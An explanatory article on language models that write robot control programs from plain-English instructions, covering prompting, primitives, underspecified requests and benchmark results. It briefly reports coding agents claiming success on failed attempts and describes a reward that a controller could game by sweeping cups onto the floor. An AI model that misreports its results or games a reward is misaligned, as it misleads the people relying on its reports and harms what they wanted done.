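# Language models that write robot control programs from plain-English instructions: how they fail and which checks catch the failures

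## What a model-written control program is

A model-written control program is code that a language model writes to operate a robot. A robot control program reads the cameras and joint sensors, works out where the gripper should go next and sends commands to the motors. For decades engineers wrote these programs by hand, usually one task at a time. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write them. A person makes a request in everyday English, the model receives it along with a list of functions for controlling the robot, and the model writes code that the robot's computer runs. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gave the approach its usual name.

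The best of these systems now do better than human programmers on simple tasks. In *OpenRUA*, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, a commercial programming assistant, a terminal on a simulated robot's computer, documentation and a few starter scripts. It completed 99.0% of trials on CaP-Bench, compared with an average of 82.6% for programs written by human experts. CaP-Bench is a set of seven manipulation tasks, such as stacking cubes and wiping up a spill. On a broader set of kitchen tasks, Claude Code completed 39.4%.

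Some failures are easy to spot because the program crashes with an error message. In a silent error, the program finishes without an error message but produces the wrong result.

### Four cups and a laptop

The following example is invented. Someone working at a desk says to a robot arm, "clear the cups off the desk." The desk holds two empty cups, a half-full cup of coffee, a cup of pens and an open laptop. The robot offers five functions. `find` takes a word and returns a list of the objects in view that match it. `get_pos` returns the position of a named thing. `pick` grasps an object and lifts it, `place` carries it in a straight line to a position and sets it down, and `say` speaks a sentence aloud. A model might write this:

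```python
# clear the cups off the desk
sink = get_pos("sink")
for cup in find("cup"):
    pick(cup)
    place(cup, sink)
say("The cups are off the desk.")
```

The robot finds four cups. It takes the two empty ones to the sink, carries the coffee over the open laptop, which lies on the straight line to the sink, and then puts the cup of pens in the sink. It correctly reports that the cups are off the desk.

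The instruction is the words the person spoke. The intent is everything the person wanted to happen or to avoid, including what they left unsaid. Here, they presumably also wanted the pens to stay where they are and the laptop to stay dry. Each of the five functions is a primitive, a function that the program may call but that someone else wrote. The code is a policy program. Roboticists use "policy" to mean whatever turns what a robot senses into what it does.

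The designer chooses how much each primitive does, and that choice changes how much the model has to get right. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models with primitives at different levels. A high-level primitive might find an object and return a ready grasp. At the low level, the model has to outline the object in the image, work out a grasp from the depth camera and solve for the joint angles itself. Average success fell as the primitives did less.

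A run leaves behind an execution trace, the record of which functions the program called, with what arguments, what they returned and what the cameras saw. For the desk, part of it would look like this:

```
get_pos("sink")      -> (1.20, 0.45, 0.10)
find("cup")          -> [cup_1, cup_2, cup_3, cup_4]
pick(cup_1)          -> done
place(cup_1, sink)   -> done
...
pick(cup_4)          -> done
place(cup_4, sink)   -> done
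```

Nothing in these lines distinguishes the pens from an empty cup. Someone would have to look at the images.

In the example, the model writes the program once and doesn't revise it. A coding agent, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model that writes code, runs it, reads the results and revises the code over several turns. After the first run, an agent might photograph the sink, notice the pens and take them back. But it would have to start from the desk as the first program left it. Fu and colleagues never reset the scene within a trial, and a real office can't be reset. A revised program can therefore retrieve the pens, but it can't reverse some other mistakes, such as spilling coffee into a keyboard.

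### Other ways for a model to direct a robot

A language model can direct a robot without writing a policy program, but the alternatives leave much less to inspect. One alternative is to choose ready-made skills one at a time, as in SayCan, a 2022 Google system described in *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026). The model scores each skill on a menu by how well it fits the request, and the score is adjusted by a learned estimate of whether the skill can succeed from the robot's current state. The robot carries out the highest-scoring skill, and the process repeats. This limits the robot to the skills on the menu. Liang and colleagues give the example of a request to move a Coke can a bit to the right. A menu helps only if someone has already built a skill for moving things a bit to the right, whereas a program can read the gripper's position and add 0.1 to one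 coordinate. On long tasks with unfamiliar wording, their programs succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 64% for a planner that wrote its steps in words.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, uses neither a menu nor a program. It is a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements directly. It learns from recordings. OpenVLA, a well-known example, trained on 970,000 of them, according to *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). If a VLA puts the pens in the sink, there is no line of code to correct, because the behaviour is encoded in millions or billions of numerical weights.

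The model can also write code that scores behaviour and leave the movements to another system. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023), a model turned the request to make a robot dog stand on two feet into a few targets: torso pitched at 90 degrees and 0.7 metres up, front feet at 0.7 metres, back feet on the ground. Each target becomes a penalty for missing it. For a torso at height *h*, the term is −*w*(*h* − 0.7)², where the weight *w* sets how much that target counts relative to the others. The sum of these terms is the reward function, and a separate controller searches many times a second for the movements that maximise it. Other systems use the reward to train a neural network, which takes far longer.

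Yu and colleagues' method handled 90% of their 17 tasks, compared with 50% for policy programs that used fixed primitives, so it has an advantage for athletic movement. But a reward defines only what counts as good. If the reward for the desk were one point for every cup no longer on it, a controller could earn full marks by sweeping all four onto the floor.

A policy program specifies the robot's actions in text. Before the robot moves, a person or other software can read the program, run it in a simulator, change one line and run it again. Li and colleagues point out that a skill-chooser produces only a record of choices it has already made.

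### From intent to behaviour

A person describes what they want in an instruction, the model turns the instruction into a program, and the arm carries out the program in a particular room. Part of what the person meant can be lost at each of these three steps.

People giving instructions leave things out, in widely varying ways, and include details they don't care about. Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Distill*, describe a nurse who tells a robot to fetch medication from the pharmacy, go to room 1201 and hand it to the patient. On the way, the robot meets the patient in the corridor. A robot that follows the instruction literally continues to the empty room and then comes back. The nurse wanted the patient to have the medication, and the room number was only a guess about where the patient would be. Adding more detail to the instruction would not have helped, because the problem came from including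 the room number.

The model then turns the words into code, and where they allow two readings, it picks one. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives an example from ordinary programming, a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every number that repeats and return 1, 3, 4. Models usually write the first version. The code looks right and runs, and a user who meant the second gets no sign that there was a choice. Lahiri uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. The cup program also contains such a choice. The instruction doesn't mention a sink, and although the model's choice of one was reasonable, a person who wanted the cups on the kitchen counter would only find out afterwards.

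A program's behavior depends on the room and on the primitives it calls. `find("cup")` returns whatever an image-recognition model labels as a cup, and `pick` may close the gripper beside the handle. When Fu and colleagues trained a small model to write better robot code by rewarding it when its programs succeeded, they gave those programs exact object positions from the simulator. With realistic vision, a correct program could fail because of a vision error, and training would then penalize the model for correct code.

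No single component is clearly to blame for the robot's mistake with the cup of pens, because a change at any of three points would have prevented it. The person could have said "dirty cups", the model could have written a check for contents, or the recognition software could have labelled the object a pen holder, though "cup" was also correct.

### Four standards a program can meet

Liang and Zeng (2022) conceded in *Robots That Write Their Own Code*, Google's announcement of its method, that they could not tell in advance whether a generated program would be useful. "Useful" can refer to four standards. A program parses if the computer can read it as valid code. It runs to the end if no error stops it. It reaches the stated goal if the finished scene passes an exact test of what the instruction asked for. It does what the person meant if the person, knowing everything that happened, would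 accept the result. The cup program meets the first three standards.

A parser checks only a program's grammar, so it accepts `find("cpu")` as readily as `find("cup")`. Models mostly get the grammar right. Li and colleagues cite ViLaIn, a 2024 system that translates instructions into problem files for a planning program. At least 99% of its files were valid in form, but in the hardest setting only 58% led to a plan that a checker accepted, before any robot moved.

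Running to the end is a stronger result, since it shows that the functions the program calls exist and accept its inputs, but it is still poor evidence that the robot did the task. Lyu and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and supporting software on 25 simulated tasks, with three attempts at each, and scored every attempt with a hidden program that inspected the simulated world. GPT-6 Astra submitted 2,167 programs, of which only 10 (0.46%) raised an error, but it failed 20 of its 75 attempts. In 12 of those failures, the arm reached the right place but then did not get hold of the object, did not finish the step, or lost what it had achieved. Claude Sonnet 5 had the second-lowest error rate of the nine, 2.30%, but succeeded in only 2 of 75 attempts, while Gemini 3.6 Flash had more than double that error rate and succeeded in 15. The comparison is rough, because Sonnet issued most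 of its commands one at a time and usually ran out of its allowance before finishing.

A function raises an error when it receives something it cannot handle, but closing the gripper on air is a valid command, so it raises no error. The program's own report is not reliable evidence of success either. The last line of the cup program would report success even if all four cups had slipped from the gripper. Coding agents can look at the scene, and their reports are more accurate but still unreliable. Astra reported success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts, and Claude Opus 5, in the better of its two set-ups, did so in 13 of 38.

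*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact form to the difference between reaching the stated goal and doing what the person meant, for programs that configure servers. Among all the programs that could be written in some language, those whose effects the person would accept form a subset, *U*. A program *p* is correct if and only if *p* ∈ *U*. Nobody can test this directly, because the person cannot read the code and the computer, which can, has no access to what the person wants. Engineers can instead write a specification, an exact statement of what a program must achieve or never do, and test whether *p* belongs to *S*, the set of programs that satisfy it. If the specification omits some requirements but gets nothing wrong, *S* contains all of *U* as well as programs the person would reject.

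The cup program belongs to the surplus. It is in *S* because it leaves no cup on the desk, but it is not in *U*. For a robot, *U* also depends on the scene. If the desk had held only the two empty cups, the same code would have been correct.

A specification can also be wrong in a way that makes *S* exclude programs the person would have accepted. Robot benchmarks usually score a run with a success predicate, a yes-or-no test on the final state of the world. In 14 of the episodes Chu and colleagues examined, the agent pulled a drawer open by 62 to 136 millimetres and stopped, but the predicate required more than 140, a threshold the instruction did not mention. Of 413 failed episodes, they traced 79 to a criterion the instruction did not state and another 19 to a predicate that contradicted the instruction. Nearly a quarter of the recorded failures are therefore weak evidence that the robot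 did anything a person would object to.

More often, the stated goal omits a requirement. A test of the final state doesn't check how the robot got there, so the cup program isn't penalized for carrying the coffee over the laptop. *EvoPlan* (2026) gives an example from driving, where a planner can reach the destination in its instruction but run a red light on the way. Some omissions are visible in the final state, but only to someone who knows to look for them. In a test case from *TaskGround* (2026), a person with a few minutes for lunch plans to make a sandwich at the counter and drink some water at the table, and asks a household robot to get the area ready. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wiped the surfaces but didn't wash the cup. GPT-5 did wash the cup when given the same instruction.

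## How the model is prompted to write the program

In 2022, Liang and colleagues got a language model to write robot programs without training it on robots. They used Codex, an OpenAI model that had learned to continue computer code. They gave it a prompt containing a few instructions and the code to carry them out, followed by a new instruction, and the model wrote the code for that one. Most of the method's strengths and weaknesses come from what the prompt contains.

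### Hints, examples and a new instruction

A prompt in their style for the desk robot could look like this (the example is again invented):

```python
from desk_robot import find, get_pos, pick, place, say

# put the pens in the drawer.
drawer = get_pos("drawer")
for pen in find("pen"):
    pick(pen)
    place(pen, drawer)
say("The pens are in the drawer.")

# clear the cups off the desk.
```

The import line shows the model which functions it can use. The example below it pairs an instruction, written as a comment that Python ignores, with code that carries it out. The last line is the new instruction. The model then writes the code most likely to come next, which is the policy program.

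The cup program follows the pen example almost line for line. It finds the objects, loops over them and announces success at the end. The example doesn't check that the pens reached the drawer before the robot announces success, so the cup program has no such check either. Liang and colleagues found that bugs in the examples led to incorrect code, and they advise anyone who gets a bad program to look first for a mistake in the example closest to the instruction. A missing check is harder to find that way, because the example works on the desk its author had in mind.

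Codex could not take images as input, so in the table-top prompts a line above each instruction lists the objects present, such as a blue bowl and a red block. That list is the model's only information about the scene when it writes the program. On the real robot, every object needed a unique name because the vision software couldn't keep track of which of two identical objects was which. The software also found blocks more reliably when the program called them squares.

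The system can keep each instruction and its code in the prompt and add the next instruction below them. A person can then say "undo that" and get a sensible program, because the prompt still contains the code to be undone.

### Functions that do not exist yet

Sometimes the model calls a function that hasn't been defined. Liang and colleagues' system searches each new program for such calls and prompts the model again, this time with examples of function-writing, to define each missing function. It then searches the new definitions in the same way until nothing is missing. This method, which they call hierarchical code generation, raised the pass rate on 37 robotics programming problems from 81% to 95% for the larger Codex model, but only from 54% to 57% for a smaller one.

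In one case, the model wrote a function to compute the area an object takes up in the image. The function multiplies width by height, using the output of `get_obj_bbox_xyxy`. The prompt didn't explain what `get_obj_bbox_xyxy` returns, but the model correctly inferred from `xyxy` that it returns two opposite corners of a box. A vaguer name could also have fit a function that returns one corner, a width and a height. The same code would have run on that output but produced wrong areas.

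Suppose the model had written `if is_empty(cup)` before the command to pick up each cup. The system would prompt it to define `is_empty`, but none of the robot's five primitives checks a cup's contents. The model might define the function to check whether the cup appears in `find("empty cup")`. The check would then work only if the recognition software could tell an empty cup from a full one, though it would look like a sensible precaution to anyone reading the main program.

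The system quickly checks the program for forbidden code, then runs it with Python's `exec`, passing in a dictionary of the functions the program may call. A call to a robot function outside the dictionary stops the program with an error. The dictionary doesn't restrict how the program uses the functions it contains, so the program can call `place` to put either cups or pens in a sink.

Liang and Zeng warned that a program may do unintended things with real hardware unless someone checks it by hand. They suggested safety limits on the primitives, but added that new combinations of known primitives might not be equally safe. For example, picking up a cup and moving the arm are each harmless on their own, but combining them can carry the coffee over the laptop.

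### How "a bit" becomes ten centimetres

People rarely specify distances when they instruct a robot, but the robot's functions require them. Liang and colleagues print programs that show where these numbers come from. The first, second and fourth rows below give distances in metres, and the third gives a speed.

| Words in the instruction | Number already in the prompt | Number the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
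| "toward the right" | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "a bit to the right" | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| "again but faster" | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| "to the right 5cm at a time" | 0.3 | 0.05 |

The person giving the instruction chose the number only in the last row. In the first row, the model took the distance from an example about moving something to the left and changed the sign. For "a bit" it wrote a smaller number than the example's, and for "faster" it doubled the speed. The model learned these adjustments in training, but the starting values came from whoever wrote the examples. If that person had been thinking of a warehouse and written 3 instead of 0.3, the number for "a bit" would probably have been larger too.

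Ten centimetres is a fair reading of "a bit" for toy blocks on a table. If someone asks the desk robot to move the coffee a bit away from the laptop, ten centimetres may still leave it close enough to spill on the keyboard. The program would run without an error, and a person who doesn't read code would never see the number in it.

Vague distances were also the method's weakest point in simulated tests. One task was to put a block "a lot" to one side of a bowl, a phrase that the test rules excluded from the examples. The programs succeeded in 38% of trials, the lowest rate on any task. The model had to choose a distance, and the scoring program presumably used its own definition of "a lot".

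### What the 2022 tests showed

Liang and colleagues tested the programs on a simulated arm with coloured blocks and bowls. They ran 50 trials of each of 14 tasks, varying the objects and starting layouts, and counted a task as seen if its wording could appear in the prompt. On seen tasks with many steps, such as putting every block in the bowl of the same colour, the programs succeeded 97.2% of the time. On unseen tasks with unfamiliar objects, they succeeded 80% of the time when the task had many steps and 62% when it depended on spatial relations, such as arranging the blocks in a diagonal line.

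The 80% is an average of very uneven results. Putting the blocks in different corners worked 98% of the time, but putting them in bowls of *mismatched* colours worked only 60% of the time. The planner that wrote its steps in words succeeded 92% of the time on the mismatched bowls. An example about matching colours may have led the model to write programs that matched them, though the published results don't show whether it did. Poor vision is an unlikely explanation, since a scripted detector supplied the objects' positions.

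Liang and colleagues acknowledged that their method assumes every instruction is feasible. If every example in the prompt shows a robot complying, the model will probably write a program that tries to comply too, even when the instruction involves a shelf the robot can't reach.

The researchers could not generate many programs and keep a correct one, because they had no way to tell in advance which programs were correct. This method works well when tests are available. On a standard set of ordinary programming problems, Codex had a 39.8% chance of writing a correct program in one attempt and a 95.7% chance of writing at least one in 100 attempts. But nobody has written tests for a request that someone has just spoken, so the robot ran the single most likely program. The researchers also tried having a model repair faulty code, but left that step out because the repairs were inconsistent and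 sometimes changed what a function did.

### High-level and low-level primitives

All of these success rates depend on the functions the designers supplied. In the simulated tests, one call to `put_first_on_second` picked up an object, carried it and set it down, so the model did not have to write code for holding a block.

The next two fragments both grasp a cup. They are simplified from programs that Fu and colleagues print, with a cup in place of their cubes. The first uses high-level primitives:

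```python
position, rotation = sample_grasp_pose("cup")
open_gripper()
goto_pose(position, rotation, z_approach=0.1)
close_gripper()
```

The second uses low-level ones:

```python
masks = segment_sam3_text_prompt(rgb, "cup")
best = max(masks, key=lambda m: m["score"])
grasps, scores = plan_grasp(depth, intrinsics, best["mask"])
grasp = camera_pose @ grasps[np.argmax(scores)]
position, rotation = split_pose(grasp)
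open_gripper()
move_to_joints(solve_ik(position, rotation))
close_gripper()
```

The first line of the longer version outlines everything in the camera image that looks like a cup and gives each outline a confidence score. The second line keeps the outline with the highest score. `plan_grasp` then proposes ways to grip that object, and the next line picks the most promising grip and converts it from the camera's coordinates to the robot's. `solve_ik` calculates the joint angles that bring the gripper there. `split_pose` stands for geometry code that the model would also have to write.

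With four cups in view, the second line determines which one the robot picks up. The short version makes that choice inside `sample_grasp_pose`, where nobody reading the program can see it. The program also loses the confidence scores, so it can't stop and ask when the best match is poor. In one trial that Fu and colleagues describe, the high-level function returned a grasp point about 10 centimetres from the robot's base, when the cube was about 70 centimetres away. The program had no check for this and carried on.

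High-level primitives also make it hard to judge the model's ability. Fu and colleagues argue that they mask failures in low-level reasoning, and recommend testing agents mainly on low-level primitives. The choice of primitives also affects how easily someone can check a program before it runs. A program written with high-level primitives is short and easy to read but leaves out decisions that matter. Low-level primitives make those decisions visible, but the program then contains so much geometry that mistakes are easy to miss.

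The primitives also limit what a program can do. An ordinary move command sends the gripper to an exact position. To wipe a table, that position has to be right almost to the millimetre, because the cloth misses the surface if the gripper is slightly too high, and the arm presses hard enough to trip a fault if it is slightly too low. A compliant move gives way like a spring and can stop when the force passes a set level. In *GenCHiP*, Burns, Jain and colleagues (2024) took the best programs that GPT-4 had written with compliant moves and replaced those moves with ordinary ones. Success fell from 80% to zero at inserting a star-shaped peg and from 100% to zero at threading a cable through a channel, with ten attempts at each.

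Burns and colleagues later gave the model a description of the task, documentation for each function, a list of rules and, only for some tasks, examples. The rules for one cable task banned new functions, `if` statements and `while` loops, because the model kept writing loops that didn't fit the robot's software. This is nearly the opposite of the 2022 approach. It made the programs more reliable, but a program without `if` can't, for example, check whether a cup is empty before picking it up.

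### Agents that build and test their own tools

By late 2026, coding agents could write and test both the program and the functions it calls. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between two agents. A programming agent, guided by a person, writes, tests and revises tools such as pick-and-place. The researchers then freeze the tools for the evaluation. An execution agent receives the instruction, looks at the camera images and calls one tool at a time. Each tool carries out a whole movement, from approaching the object to letting go and backing away, then returns a list of the stages it completed. The agent checks the camera images again before choosing the next call.

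Four models each tried five simulated tasks five times, including pouring, folding clothes and stacking blocks. The models succeeded in 18% of attempts when they steered the robot's fingertips directly and in 53% when they used the tools. Part of the gain comes from one task, swapping two blocks, because one of the tools had a procedure unusually well suited to it. Without that task, the success rates were 22.5% with direct steering and 42.5% with the tools.

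In a further test, two of the models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded less often when they had to write the whole program in advance. They could first study the scene, measure distances and get a plan from the tools, all without moving the robot. Each then wrote one program that called the tools and ran without the model. The program could take new pictures and react to them, but only in ways the model had anticipated. These programs succeeded in 12 of 50 attempts. When the same models used the same tools but decided what to do next after every call, they succeeded in 28 of 50.

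The models still failed in some attempts when they watched and decided after each step. A person using the same tools through a graphical interface succeeded in 23 of 25 attempts, so most of the remaining failures seem to come from the models' choices about where to grip and what to do next. Folding is the clearest example. Over seven revisions, the programming agent adapted a tool for rigid objects to handle cloth. With this tool, the models succeeded in 3 of 20 attempts and a person in 4 of 5, mainly because the models often tried to pinch the very tip of a sleeve, where the robot's fingers closed on nothing.

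Programs written in advance can do much better if the agent has tried them on the real robot. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 developed a separate program for each of eight tasks on a real two-armed robot, including packing shoes in a box and plugging in a charger. It ran its code, looked at what went wrong and revised it. People could reset the scene at most ten times per task. The agent could also ask a person to demonstrate a movement by guiding the robot's arms, or build a simulation for testing. The team then froze the programs and ran each one 30 times with no model or person involved. The programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials, or 92.1%.

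This is consistent with the 12 out of 50, because the robots and tasks were different. Ge and colleagues' models also had to finish their programs before the robot moved, whereas in *ACE-CaP-0* most of the mistakes could show up during development.

In the charger task, where the agent practiced also seemed to matter. A program it refined entirely in simulation failed all 30 real trials because it couldn't grasp the plug. The simulated images were cleaner than real ones, and the simulated depth camera lacked the real camera's blind spot at close range. When the agent worked on the real robot and used simulation only for particular questions, the resulting program succeeded every time. The team ran the development process only once under each condition, so another run might have turned out differently.

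This kind of preparation suits a job the robot will do many times. The charger program took 2.6 hours to develop, which is reasonable for a factory but not for someone who wants four cups moved. For a one-off request, an agent can use already-tested tools, but the sequence of calls will be new.

### What agents do when they can choose

Agents don't always write a program when they have other options. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a large collection of simulated robot tasks and let them choose between sending movements directly, writing a program to produce them and training a neural network. Another coding agent then labelled the approach used in a sample of 1,489 attempts.

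How agents chose to control the robot depended heavily on the conditions. In the setting closest to ordinary use of a real robot, the agent has only the robot's sensors and usually can't reset the scene, but the simulation waits while it thinks. There, 61% of attempts used direct control, sending a short series of movements and looking at the result before choosing the next. When agents could read the exact state of the simulated world and restart as often as they liked, 82% of attempts used a program to work out the movements. When the simulation kept running while the agent was thinking, 97% used a program, since a model that stops to think about each movement is too slow to catch a ball. Only six attempts in the sample trained a network.

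An agent can look at the scene after each movement with little disadvantage if nothing changes while it looks, which is mostly true of a desk with some cups on it. But an agent that works this way leaves no complete program for anyone to read before the robot starts. The tools of Ge and colleagues are a partial exception. Someone can inspect and test the code for picking up a cup in advance, but the execution agent decides to pick up the cup of pens while the robot is already at work.

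## Instructions that leave out what matters

A model has to work from what the person said, whether it writes a whole program or chooses one movement at a time. The instruction "Clear the cups off the desk" is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open things that success depends on, in this case at least four. A cup that was too far away would add a fifth problem. Each of the five needs a different remedy.

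### Five defects in one request

"Cup" is ambiguous because it can mean anything cup-shaped, including the pen holder, or only something people drink from. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), a study of when a robot should act, ask or refuse, defines an ambiguous instruction as one with several admissible readings that lead to different robot actions, such as "put a bolt in tray 1" in a workshop that stocks three types of bolt. Applying this definition takes some common sense, since the person doesn't care which of the two empty cups the robot moves first, even though the movements differ.

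In an instruction to take cups off a desk, the word "off" is vague. People agree on what it means but not on exactly where it stops applying. A cup in the sink is off the desk, but a cup on a tray on the desk could count either way. The person can settle an ambiguous word by picking one of its readings, but a vague word needs someone to draw a line, for example by saying that no cup may end up within 20 centimetres of the desk.

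An instruction that never mentions the destination is missing a detail, which is a different defect from ambiguous wording. *CIRRA* (2026) describes a household robot system that checks for the two separately. It first checks whether each action in a request matches exactly one of the robot's skills, and then whether the request gives a location.

The unstated constraint about the laptop is easier to overlook than a missing destination. `place` won't run without a position, so the model has to supply one. No function has an argument for "don't spill coffee on the laptop", so a program can have a value for every argument and still not account for the laptop. The person also didn't say to keep the cups intact or leave the monitor standing, because any human helper would know to do so. Derner's "unsafe" category covers instructions whose literal reading breaks a safety rule, but the model receives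 those rules in the scene description, so the category covers the laptop only if someone thought of it beforehand and included a rule.

Finally, suppose one of the empty cups stands in a far corner, beyond the arm's reach. The robot then can't carry out the instruction, however carefully the person words it. The most useful response would probably be to move the cups it can reach and report the one left behind.

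### How a program fills the gaps

Here is the cup program again, with comments added to show what the model assumed:

```python
sink = get_pos("sink")     # the destination is a guess
for cup in find("cup"):    # a cup is whatever the detector labels "cup"
    pick(cup)              # every cup is within reach
    place(cup, sink)       # the straight line to the sink is safe
say("The cups are off the desk.")
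```

The model has to choose a destination, just as it had to choose a distance for "a bit", and its training makes some choices more likely than others. Lahiri contrasts this with a human programmer, who settles such questions through knowledge of the field and conversation. The finished code would contain the same `sink` if the person had said "put the cups in the sink", so it doesn't show that the model chose the destination.

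The model often has no way to express doubt. It could write a comment such as "not sure about the pen holder", but the robot's computer ignores comments. It could make the robot ask a question with `say`, but none of the five primitives returns an answer.

Most of these guesses are welcome. Someone who wants the cups gone doesn't want to discuss how to grip them, and would probably have chosen the sink too. A silent guess is reasonable when nearly everyone would make the same one, or when a wrong guess is easy to put right. Choosing the sink for dirty cups meets the first condition. Moving the pens mostly meets the second, although they may get wet. The route over the laptop meets neither, but the program handles all three guesses the same way.

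### What extra detail changed

*RoboInspector* (Ying, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on how the level of detail in instructions affects robot programs. The researchers tested eight language models: four from OpenAI's GPT series, three from Alibaba's Qwen series, and DeepSeek-V3. The models wrote code within two existing frameworks, Liang and colleagues' Code as Policies and VoxPoser. In VoxPoser, the model's code marks regions of space that the arm should approach or avoid. The researchers ran each of 216 combinations of task, instruction and model 50 times, for 10,800 trials in all.

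The instructions had three levels of detail. The shortest named an object and an action, as in "throw the rubbish". The next added a purpose, as in "drop the rubbish into the bin". The longest also stated conditions, such as the limits of the arm's workspace. The table gives the average success rate of the eight models on the five harder tasks, all in VoxPoser.

| Task | Object and action | Plus purpose | Plus conditions |
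|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a block to a target | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Change a clock | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Take out a light bulb | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Put rubbish in a bin | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Open a wine bottle | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

For three simpler tasks (grasping, moving and rotating an object), there was no separate purpose to add to the instructions. Going directly from the shortest instruction to the longest raised average success by 10 to 15 percentage points in VoxPoser and 8 to 13 in Code as Policies. The researchers used Code as Policies only for these simple tasks, so the results for harder ones come from a single framework.

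### Four ways the programs failed

Ying and colleagues sorted the failures into four types, including Nonsense, Disorder and Infeasible. Nonsense is output that the robot's software can't run, usually because the model added an explanation or an `import` line that the prompt had forbidden. Disorder means steps in an unworkable order, such as opening the gripper before the arm reaches the bin. Infeasible programs send the arm somewhere it can't go. The camera's view extended beyond the arm's reach, and nothing checked the coordinates before they went to the arm.

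Badpose means the gripper arrives in the right place at the wrong angle. The motion software treated both the gripper and the object as single points, which ignores their shape. In the wine bottle task, the gripper consistently got near the cap, but often at an angle that shifted or damaged the bottle instead of opening it.

For the rubbish task, adding up the published counts for all eight models gives the following numbers of failures, out of 400 trials per column:

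| Failure type | Object and action | Plus purpose | Plus conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 74 | 87 | 82 |
| Disorder | 90 | 24 | 24 |
| Infeasible | 38 | 23 | 20 |
| Badpose | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Total | 202 | 166 | 126 |

Mentioning the bin in the instruction removed nearly three quarters of the Disorder failures. Ying and colleagues attribute these failures to the model not working out what an action is for when it is given only the action. But "throw the rubbish" doesn't mention a bin, so a robot that lets go early has arguably done what it was told. Some of these failures may therefore come from a missing detail rather than poor planning.

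The total fell by less than the Disorder count did because other failures increased. A trial that no longer fails early can still fail later, which may be why Badpose appears in the middle column. It is harder to explain why Badpose disappears in the last column, since the workspace limits have no obvious effect on the gripper's angle.

Adding detail to the instructions did not reduce Nonsense errors. GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen-turbo, two of the weakest models, made most of these errors at every level of detail, and GPT-4 made none on this task. Lyu and colleagues found in their tests that newer models rarely make such mistakes.

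For the wine bottle, Badpose rose from 39% of the classified failures to 58% when the instruction included a purpose, and it remained the largest category when the instruction also included conditions. Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, separate three sources of doubt about a plan: the instruction may be unclear, the task may be unfamiliar, or a clear plan may still fail when the robot carries it out. The wine bottle is mostly an example of the third, which a better-worded instruction can do little to fix.

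### How strong the evidence is

More detailed instructions went with higher success on every task, but the study's formula claims more than that. Before the experiments, Ying and colleagues assumed that reliability *R* follows this rule:

*R* ∝ (number of elements in the instruction) / (number of movement types in the task)

Ying and colleagues assume that the success rate is proportional to the number of elements in the instruction (object, action, purpose and conditions) and inversely proportional to the number of movement types in the task (grasping, moving and rotating). Going from two elements to four should therefore double the success rate, but on the rubbish task it rose by only 38%. A task with two movement types should succeed half as often as a task with one, but with the shortest instructions, sliding a block (one type) succeeded 62% of the time and taking out a light bulb (two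 types) 58%. The results support the direction of both relationships but not the proportions, which the researchers never fitted to the data. They nevertheless write that the results validate their assumption.

The scoring also favoured the most detailed instructions. These prompted the model to explain in words when an object was out of reach, and Ying and colleagues didn't count such a refusal as a failure. But the general prompt told the models not to add explanations, so if a model given a shorter instruction had written "the rubbish is out of reach", they would presumably have counted the answer as a Nonsense failure.

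In the simple moving task, average success in VoxPoser rose from 0.73 to 0.83 with the detailed instructions, mostly because Infeasible failures dropped. Refusals could have produced much of that drop, but the published counts don't separate them from completed movements. Refusing an impossible request is good behaviour, so a fair comparison would have credited it at all three levels.

People also wouldn't normally state the conditions. One sample instruction ends "with the executable space defined as (100, 100, 100)". Ying and colleagues concede that users can't be expected to supply physical limits before the robot starts, and these limits belong more naturally in the robot's own software. Users can easily add a purpose, so the rise from 0.50 to 0.59 from mentioning the bin is more relevant to ordinary use than the full rise to 0.69.

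All eight models are old by late-2026 standards, and even DeepSeek-V3 dates from December 2024. The exact success rates probably don't apply to current models, but a program still has to specify where the rubbish goes when the instruction doesn't mention a bin.

### A prompt for repairing failed programs

Ying and colleagues also tried to fix failed programs. After a failure, the robot returned to its starting position and a person saved the code. The model then received a new prompt with the original instruction, the example code, the failed program, and descriptions of the failure types with advice on avoiding them. It had one attempt to write a better program.

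The researchers tested this in simulation and on a small real arm, using only the shortest instructions. Average success improved on every task, by up to 35%. But they compared these results with the original success rates, which doesn't show how much the advice helped beyond giving the model another try. If half of all first attempts succeed and a second attempt is just as likely to work, retrying the failures would raise the total to 75% without any advice. A plain retry would probably have helped less than that here, because the researchers had set the models to vary their answers very little.

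The repair prompt adds no information about what the person wanted. It can include an instruction to reach the destination before opening the gripper, but not the fact that the cups belong on the kitchen counter. The repair also depends on someone noticing the failure.

### Newer models still guess

Models from 2026 still tend to act on requests they should question. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave six models photographs of real scenes, each with an instruction that the researchers considered unsuitable to carry out as given. The models had to plan the robot's actions, and the researchers counted how often the models expressed doubt or asked what the person meant.

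Gemini 2.5 Flash held back most often, on 39.0% of the 6,069 instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for planning robot actions, held back on 16.5%. On average, the six models held back 41.3% of the time when an instruction mentioned something that wasn't in the picture, such as a rubber duck. They held back only 2.6% of the time when several objects fitted the description, which is similar to the cup of pens example.

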